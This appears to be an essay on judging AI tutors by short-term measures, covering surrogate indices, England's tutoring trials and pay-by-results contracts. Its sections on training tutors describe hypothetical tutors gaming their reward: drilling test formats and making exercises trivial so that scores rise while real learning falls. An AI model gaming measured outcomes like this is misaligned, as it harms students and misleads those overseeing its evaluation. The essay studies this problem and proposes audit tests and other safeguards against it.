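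Google's tutor will face a test that Google doesn't run. In June 2026 the Education Endowment Foundation opened a £2.5 million fund for research on how AI affects learning, according to Kenney (2026), in *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*. The foundation has since announced three randomized trials for spring and summer 2027, in *EEF launches three landmark studies*:

| What the trial compares | Students | Test | Schools (at most) |
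|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's Guided Learning mode with usual homework support | Year 9 mathematics | In class, to measure the effect of six weeks' use | 51 |
| Guided and standard modes of Copilot or Gemini with revision without AI | Year 10 science | Without help, one to two weeks after revising | 63 |
| Learning with and without AI tools | Year 9 biology | Learning and retention, about three weeks later | 20 |

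The biology trial will also examine how well students judge when to leave a task to the AI. All three are better than a test in the same session, but their longest delay is about three weeks. The trials of earlier educational programmes found that effects were still fading six to twelve months later.

England's Department for Education is paying companies to help design a standard for AI tutoring tools and to begin building tools that meet it, according to Find Tender's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reported the selection of the companies in June. Their involvement should make the standard practical, but they will also know exactly what it rewards.

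The government promised in *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* to test the tools in schools during 2026. It aims to offer the successful ones nationally from 2027, to as many as 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. That timetable leaves time to test pupils a few months after the tutoring, but hardly a year after. Daniel Kebede, leader of the National Education Union, says in School Vacancies' *AI tutoring tools to be co created by industry and teachers* that the trials must be independent and measure more than short-term attainment. He also worries that the government will introduce the tutors whatever the trials find.

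## Combining measures, and rules for choosing and paying for tutors

An AI tutor can raise students' scores on a test they take without AI, but still leave them doing badly on a delayed test or less willing to study alone. Someone then has to decide how much each result counts. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes weighting each short-term measure by how well it predicted the long-term outcome in the past.

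### Building a forecast

Suppose a school system wants to know how a tutor used in grade 6 will affect how far its students get in education. It first takes the records of former students and fits an equation that predicts how far they got from their grade 6 test scores and attendance. Next it runs a randomized trial of the tutor and measures scores and attendance in both groups. Putting each student's results into the equation gives a forecast for that student, and the difference between the two groups' average forecasts is the estimated long-term effect. If the equation is a weighted sum, this comes to

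$$\hat{\tau} = w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2$$

where e₁ and e₂ are the tutor's effects on scores and attendance, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights from the old records. If w₁ is 0.30, and the tutor raises scores by 0.20 SD and leaves attendance unchanged, the forecast is a gain of 0.06 SD in the later outcome.

A weighted index of this kind helps in choosing between tutors only if it combines several measures. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how technology companies forecast lasting effects, describes the simpler practice of multiplying a short-term effect by a conversion factor. Multiplying every tutor's gain by the same positive number can't change the tutors' ranking.

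The method requires three assumptions. The first is that the trial measures the short-term effects correctly, which random assignment ensures. The second, *surrogacy*, is that the short-term measures capture the tutor's full effect on the later outcome. Two students with the same scores, attendance and background must have the same prospects, even if only one of them used the tutor. The third, *comparability*, is that these measures predict the later outcome for the trial's students just as they did for the students in the old records.

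Now suppose that the tutor also weakens students' habit of studying on their own, which scores and attendance don't measure, and that this lowers the later outcome by 0.10 SD. The forecast is still 0.06 SD, but the true effect is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04 SD, so the school system would buy a tutor that harms its students. Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that makes people use a product more at first but leaves fewer of them using it in the long run.

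More measures make such a reversal less likely. If the school system had measured independent study, found that the tutor lowered it by 0.40 SD, and known that each SD of independent study added 0.25 SD to the later outcome, the index would have included the missing −0.10. Athey and colleagues make the same point about online advertising. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait gets clicks without sales, so they suggest also counting the time people spend on the seller's website. By the same reasoning, they expect using several tests to reduce teaching to a single test.

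Good weights are hard to estimate. Children from richer homes tend to score higher and go further in education, so some of the weight on scores may reflect family income. Rothstein, in *Forecasting Long-Term Effects of Investments in Children and Youth*, warns that the index could therefore favour programmes that try to imitate wealthy families. Estimates from old school records can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Athey, Chetty and Imbens (2020), in *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects*, found that New York third-graders in small classes scored 0.09 lower than those in regular classes, while in a randomized experiment in other schools, small classes raised scores by 0.18. The most likely reason is that New York's schools put struggling students in small classes.

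Rothstein would rather take the weights from other experiments, such as trials of academic tutoring. A large platform could do this for outcomes a few months away, but not for earnings. If it had run fifty randomized product tests and measured both immediate and three-month results in each, it could check which immediate effects were followed by lasting ones.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

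Athey and colleagues tested their index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. They hid the later Riverside results, fitted the index to records from three other Californian counties, and tried to recover the 6.4 from early data:

| Quarters of early data | Effect so far (percentage points) | Forecast by the index (percentage points) |
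|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After a year and a half, the index was nearly right, while assuming that the early effect would last would have overestimated the programme's benefit by more than 80%. But this was an easier problem than judging a tutor, because the early data included employment itself and the first six quarters were part of the nine-year average that the index was used to forecast. The closest equivalent for a tutor would be forecasting a student's average mathematics score over several years from the first few tests, which is much easier than forecasting earnings from a post-test.

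The accuracy also depended on the surrogacy assumption, which nobody could have checked at the time. Without it, the same six quarters of data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 percentage points in employment to a rise of 12.4.

A broader test of the index was less encouraging. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) used nine randomized trials of programmes in poorer countries, such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with outcomes 5 to 20 years later. The true effects averaged 0.105 SD, and the index underestimated them by about 0.05 SD. Its typical error was about 0.10 SD, almost as large as the average effect. The test also favoured the index, because the researchers fitted each one to the control group of the same trial, which made comparability much easier to satisfy.

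Bernard and colleagues think the forecasts were too low mainly because the trials didn't measure some of the ways the programmes helped people. They suggest treating an index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. I wouldn't extend that advice to tutors trained on gains, because what the measures miss may then be harmful, as in the example where the forecast was 0.06 SD and the true effect was −0.04 SD. A company also can't reassure itself by showing that its equation predicts well in old records, because Bernard and colleagues found no sign that better prediction there went with smaller errors in the estimated effects.

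The choice of measures mattered a great deal in an earlier working paper with the same title (Bernard 2020), which tested the index on two Colombian experiments that paid families to keep children in school. The index worked well for outcomes four or five years ahead but poorly over ten years, when fewer of the short-term measures were available.

One response is to report a range. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) keeps the comparability assumption but relaxes surrogacy. It allows for a link between receiving a programme and the later outcome, even among people with the same short-term results and background. The method gives a single estimate if researchers are willing to specify how strong that link is, and a range if they aren't. Fan and colleagues use data from an anti-poverty programme in Pakistan to argue that such checks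 are important.

A school system can easily do a rough version by hand. If a tutor's hidden effect could be as large as 0.10 SD in either direction, a forecast of 0.06 SD becomes a range from −0.04 to 0.16 SD. The school system must then judge whether a hidden harm of more than 0.06 SD is plausible. That is hard, but it is more useful than arguing about whether surrogacy holds exactly, which it almost never will.

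### Training on the forecast

A developer could also use the index as the reward for training a tutor. But the weights are based on students whose tutors and teachers weren't trying to raise the index. Suppose a tutor's first 0.20 SD of score gains comes from better explanations and leads to a gain of 0.06 SD later. Further training then raises scores by another 0.10 SD by getting the tutor to drill students on the test's question formats. The drill teaches nothing of lasting value and takes up time students would have spent studying alone, which lowers their later results by 0.05 SD. The index rises from 0.06 to 0.09 SD, while the true benefit falls from 0.06 to 0.01 SD.

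Combining measures into an index helps less when a tutor is optimized on that index than it does in an ordinary trial, because the tutor can easily raise every measure in it. If past students who did extra exercises progressed further, extra exercises will raise the tutor's score on the index. The tutor can get students to do more of them by making them trivial. But the past students did extra exercises because they were persistent, and the tutor hasn't made anyone more persistent.

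One remedy is to keep refitting the index, which requires new data on long-term outcomes. An index that forecasts a test six months away could be refitted every year, but one that forecasts college attendance would take most of a decade to refit, and by then the tutors in the data would be obsolete. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out that an index can forecast one trial correctly and fail in the next, and proposes judging it by its errors across many trials. Here, some of those trials would have to involve tutors trained on the index.

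### Contracts that pay for results

School districts that pay by results also have to choose measures and weights, usually by negotiation. In 2022–23, Denver's schools hired Cignition to tutor 924 students in mathematics online. According to Chalkbeat's *Denver Public Schools pledged to pay tutoring vendors based on their results*, the company received $720 per student regardless of results and could earn up to $940 more by meeting four targets. Two were for growth in test scores and two were for students' confidence in mathematics, as measured by surveys. As many as 89% of students met one of the confidence targets, and 72% met the academic benchmark. The district paid $1.25 million, or about $1,350 per student.

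A vendor could meet the contract's confidence target by making the work easier, because students can feel that they are learning more when they are learning less, as in the physics classes studied by Deslauriers and colleagues. Including confidence still looks sensible, since the test leaves it out. The academic targets compared scores before and after tutoring, without a control group.

Districts can build a better comparison into a contract. In its evaluation of eight districts, WestEd compared students who scored just below the cutoff for tutoring with similar students who scored just above it and didn't get tutoring. Only four of the ten programmes could be analysed this way, according to FutureEd's *What Happens When Tutoring and EdTech Vendors’ Pay Depends on Student Results?* Elsewhere, schools had filled empty places with stronger students or couldn't get eligible ones to attend.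 One district let every first-grader use its reading software unless the child had a perfect score on a kindergarten test.

Three of the four programmes had positive effects, and the fourth had run for only about two months. One of the three was an AI reading tutor that made second-graders substantially more likely to reach proficiency but didn't help older elementary students. A district that paid for the average result across all grades might have mistakenly kept or dropped the tutor for everyone.

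These contracts may do more good by getting students to use a product than by rewarding better teaching. In the eight districts, teachers put more effort into getting students to attend. Digital Promise's *New Report* (2026) similarly found much higher usage in the first districts to buy educational software under such contracts. Students used Khanmigo so little in Tennessee that raising usage could matter more than any improvement in the chatbot. But each district in the WestEd study also got about $80,000 worth of coaching on how to run its contract, and FutureEd notes that the coaching alone might explain the change. Although this remains unresolved, Michigan now requires such contracts for any school that wants part of a $50 million fund for online tutoring.

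Some vendors in the WestEd study reported losing money, and early participants interviewed for Lu, Groom-Thomas and Loeb's *Exploring the Potential of Outcomes-Based Contracting* described financial risk and complexity. Vendors under this pressure might choose students who are easy to help. One safeguard is to guarantee most of the payment. *How Outcomes Based Contracting Reshapes School District Vendor Relationships* cites standards that recommend making roughly 40% of a contract's value depend on outcomes. In Denver the share was as high as 57% ($940 out of $1,660).

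### Paying by rank

The economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal proposed a different basis for payment in *Pay for Percentile* (2012). They designed it for teachers, but it would also suit tutoring companies. Each student has a comparison group of students elsewhere who had similar earlier scores and similar classmates. They all take the same test at the end of the year, and the teacher's pay depends on the share of the group that her student outscores. If the student outscores 63 of 100, the teacher earns 63% of the maximum for that student.

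Only the order of the scores matters, so this year's test doesn't have to be comparable with last year's. Examiners can change the questions and formats completely every year, which leaves little to coach. Koretz and Béguin considered an unpredictable test impractical partly because it would make progress over time hard to measure. Barlevy and Neal propose tracking progress with a second test that doesn't affect anyone's pay.

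The scheme has other advantages over a benchmark. A student far below a pass mark is worth as much to the vendor as one just under it, since either can move up in the ranking. The vendor earns nothing extra from students who would have improved anyway, if the comparison students would have improved as much. The budget is also predictable, because the average share is always about one half when vendors' students are compared only with one another.

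If one company's tutor were 0.15 SD better than its rivals' and earlier and later scores had a correlation of 0.7, its students would outscore about 56% of comparable students. With $940 at stake per student, the scheme would pay the company about $526 per student, compared with $470 for an average vendor. With 900 students whose results were independent of one another, luck would typically move the 56% figure by only about one percentage point.

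Ranking leaves some problems unsolved. If students sign up for tutoring because they are unusually motivated, others with the same earlier scores aren't a fair comparison. If every vendor neglects independent study, the neglect won't show in their ranks, and the separate test will help only if it measures something that independent study affects. A district with one vendor would also need enough similar students elsewhere to take the same new test.

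### Training on one measure and choosing on another

A developer can separate its measures much as Barlevy and Neal do, by training tutors on immediate gains and then using a delayed test to choose among the finished versions. Delayed tests are too slow for training, and choosing among only a few versions does little to distort the test results. A district could similarly hold back part of a vendor's payment until students take a test the following autumn.

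However, a developer using a delayed test can choose only among the versions that training has produced. Suppose the lasting effects of ten versions have a standard deviation of 0.03 SD. Even with a perfect test, the version chosen would be only about 0.05 SD better than their average. If training on immediate gains had reduced the lasting benefit of all ten by 0.06 SD, say by eliminating requests for independent work, the best version would still be worse than the tutor the developer started with. The developer should therefore include the original tutor in the comparison, along with versions from early in training.

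### Setting a minimum on other outcomes

A second rule lets a developer maximize gains as long as other outcomes don't fall below a set level. For example, the rule might require that students who used the tutor be no more than 0.05 SD worse than a control group at working through a new topic alone. Such a limit is easier to agree on than an index. Parents who can't agree on how many points of mathematics are worth one point of persistence may still agree that a tutor shouldn't make children noticeably less persistent.

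The rule is weak if a tutor can pass by showing that a trial found no significant harm. With 200 students in each group, a tutor that lowers persistence by 0.10 SD, twice the limit, would pass about 83% of the time. A smaller or sloppier trial makes a harmful tutor more likely to pass. The vendor should instead have to show that any harm is smaller than the limit, which takes about 6,300 students per group if the tutor in fact does no harm. Few vendors could afford that for more than one or two outcomes, and the rule would not protect outcomes that nobody thought to measure.

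### Stopping when the audit test stops rising

The third rule turns the earlier check with fresh questions into a condition: training on gains continues only while an audit test is also rising. In this invented example, a developer checks both after each round of training:

| Round | Effect on the training test (SD) | Effect on the audit test (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
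| 3 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The developer would stop at round 3, even though scores on the training test keep rising. Under this rule, nobody has to predict how the tutor will inflate its scores, because drilled formats, copied notes and tricks no one has thought of would all raise scores on the training test but not on the audit test. The rule also allows as much optimization as the evidence supports, whereas banning training on measured gains would have given up the 0.12 SD.

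In practice the developer's results would be noisier than this table. Distinguishing 0.11 SD from 0.12 SD takes about 157,000 real students in each group, so a trial of ordinary size couldn't distinguish round 2 from round 4, or perhaps even from round 5. Simulated students can take the audit test often enough, but then the rule detects only inflation that shows up in a language model. An audit test given on the same day also misses later effects, such as the harm from dropping independent work, which Macina and colleagues' tutor did.
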